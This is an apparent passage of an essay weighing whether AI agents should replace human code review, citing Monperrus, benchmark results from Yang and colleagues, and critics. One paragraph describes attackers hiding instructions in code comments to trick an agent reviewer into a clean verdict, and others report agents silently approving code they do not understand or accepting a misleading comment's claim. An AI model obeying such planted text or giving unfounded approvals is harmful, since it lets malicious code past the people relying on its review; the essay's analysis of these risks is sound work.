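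An explanation doesn't help the reader if they can't check it. A reader can open the file to see whether "Line 17 accepts digits only" is true, but "Input is validated throughout" doesn't tell them where to look. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, from the browser-testing project Selenium, a code comment and the description of the change both asserted a behaviour that the code didn't have, and every model accepted the faulty condition. A report that quoted the comment as its reason for dismissing the suspicion would have passed the mistake on to its reader, but a test of the behaviour would have failed.

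### Should agents replace human inspection?

A person who can check a good report in minutes may not also need to read the code. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that they mostly don't. He writes that developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and that changes often wait more than a day for it. AI agents now produce code faster than people can read it. Under that pressure, reviewers approve changes because the code looks right and the tests pass, so the company pays for assurance it doesn't get. He would have independent agents review routine changes and keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must answer for the result.

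Monperrus reports no new experiment, and some of his evidence is about repairing bugs that somebody had already described, which is easier than noticing them in a review. But Yang and colleagues' later benchmark supports him on an important point. Half of its bugs had got through the original review and were found only after the code was in use. Claude Opus 5 caught 64.2% of these in its first five comments, at an average cost of about $3 per review. It also caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found in time. The best score for both kinds together rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months. A team that uses human review without the agent is almost certainly missing bugs that it could have caught for a few dollars.

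Yang and colleagues conclude that agents should work unsupervised only on narrow, low-stakes changes. The best agent in their study missed more than a quarter of the bugs that people had found. On 800 further tasks from a large company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines. The models may also have seen the public code in training, so the lower figures are probably the better guide for most companies.

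Because an agent may silently approve code it doesn't understand, Monperrus proposes requiring several agents to agree and teaching reviewers to abstain. In the closest test of the first idea, Yang and colleagues combined reviews from three different models. The share of bugs caught rose by only one to four percentage points over GPT-5.6 Sol alone, at about three and a half times the cost. Monperrus also calls agents' reviews deterministic, but Heelan's repeated runs showed that they aren't.

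He concedes that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewer in comments or other text in the code, and that nobody has fully solved this. This is a serious problem for his proposal because no person is involved, so tricking the reviewer into a clean verdict is enough to get malicious code accepted.

Some opponents think the argument about bugs misses the purpose of review. *Fragments* (2026), on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, treats review as a way of steering a program and communicating with colleagues. A feature can work perfectly even though it should never have been built. Monperrus answers that such questions belong in design documents and separate discussions, which is reasonable if teams actually have those discussions. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of what practitioners have written, points out that people learn to review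 by reviewing, which is harder to move elsewhere. If they stop, fewer of them will be able to judge the high-risk changes that Monperrus reserves for humans, or to notice when an agent's report is poor.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since both would let agents approve some changes alone and keep people for dangerous ones. Wesie, whose company sells automated security testing, would similarly have machines read code line by line and people decide on threats, architecture and the product. The two sides disagree about how many changes are safe to leave to agents. Monperrus thinks the vast majority are, including most bug fixes, but Yang and colleagues found that agents did worse on bug fixes than on other kinds of changes of similar size. Somebody also has to judge how risky a change is before anyone has looked for flaws in it. Euler's flawed donateToReserves function,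 for example, was short and let users give money away, which does not sound dangerous.

On present evidence, having a person read every line is a poor way to find bugs, and Monperrus is right that approval from a tired reviewer adds little. That doesn't make it safe to approve code without a person. The person's time is better spent trying to disprove the report by rerunning its tests, checking what it left out and asking what else an attacker would try. For a change to the wording of a help page, that may take seconds.

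It is hard to say how much this person would add. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, but their study didn't test people and agents working together. Because of how they built the benchmark, people caught every bug in one half and none in the other, and the figure adds the 64.2% of the second half that the agent caught. A company could measure the effect on its own code by planting flaws in a few hundred changes, sending some to an agent alone and others to an agent and a person who reads its report, and counting the flaws each arrangement missed.
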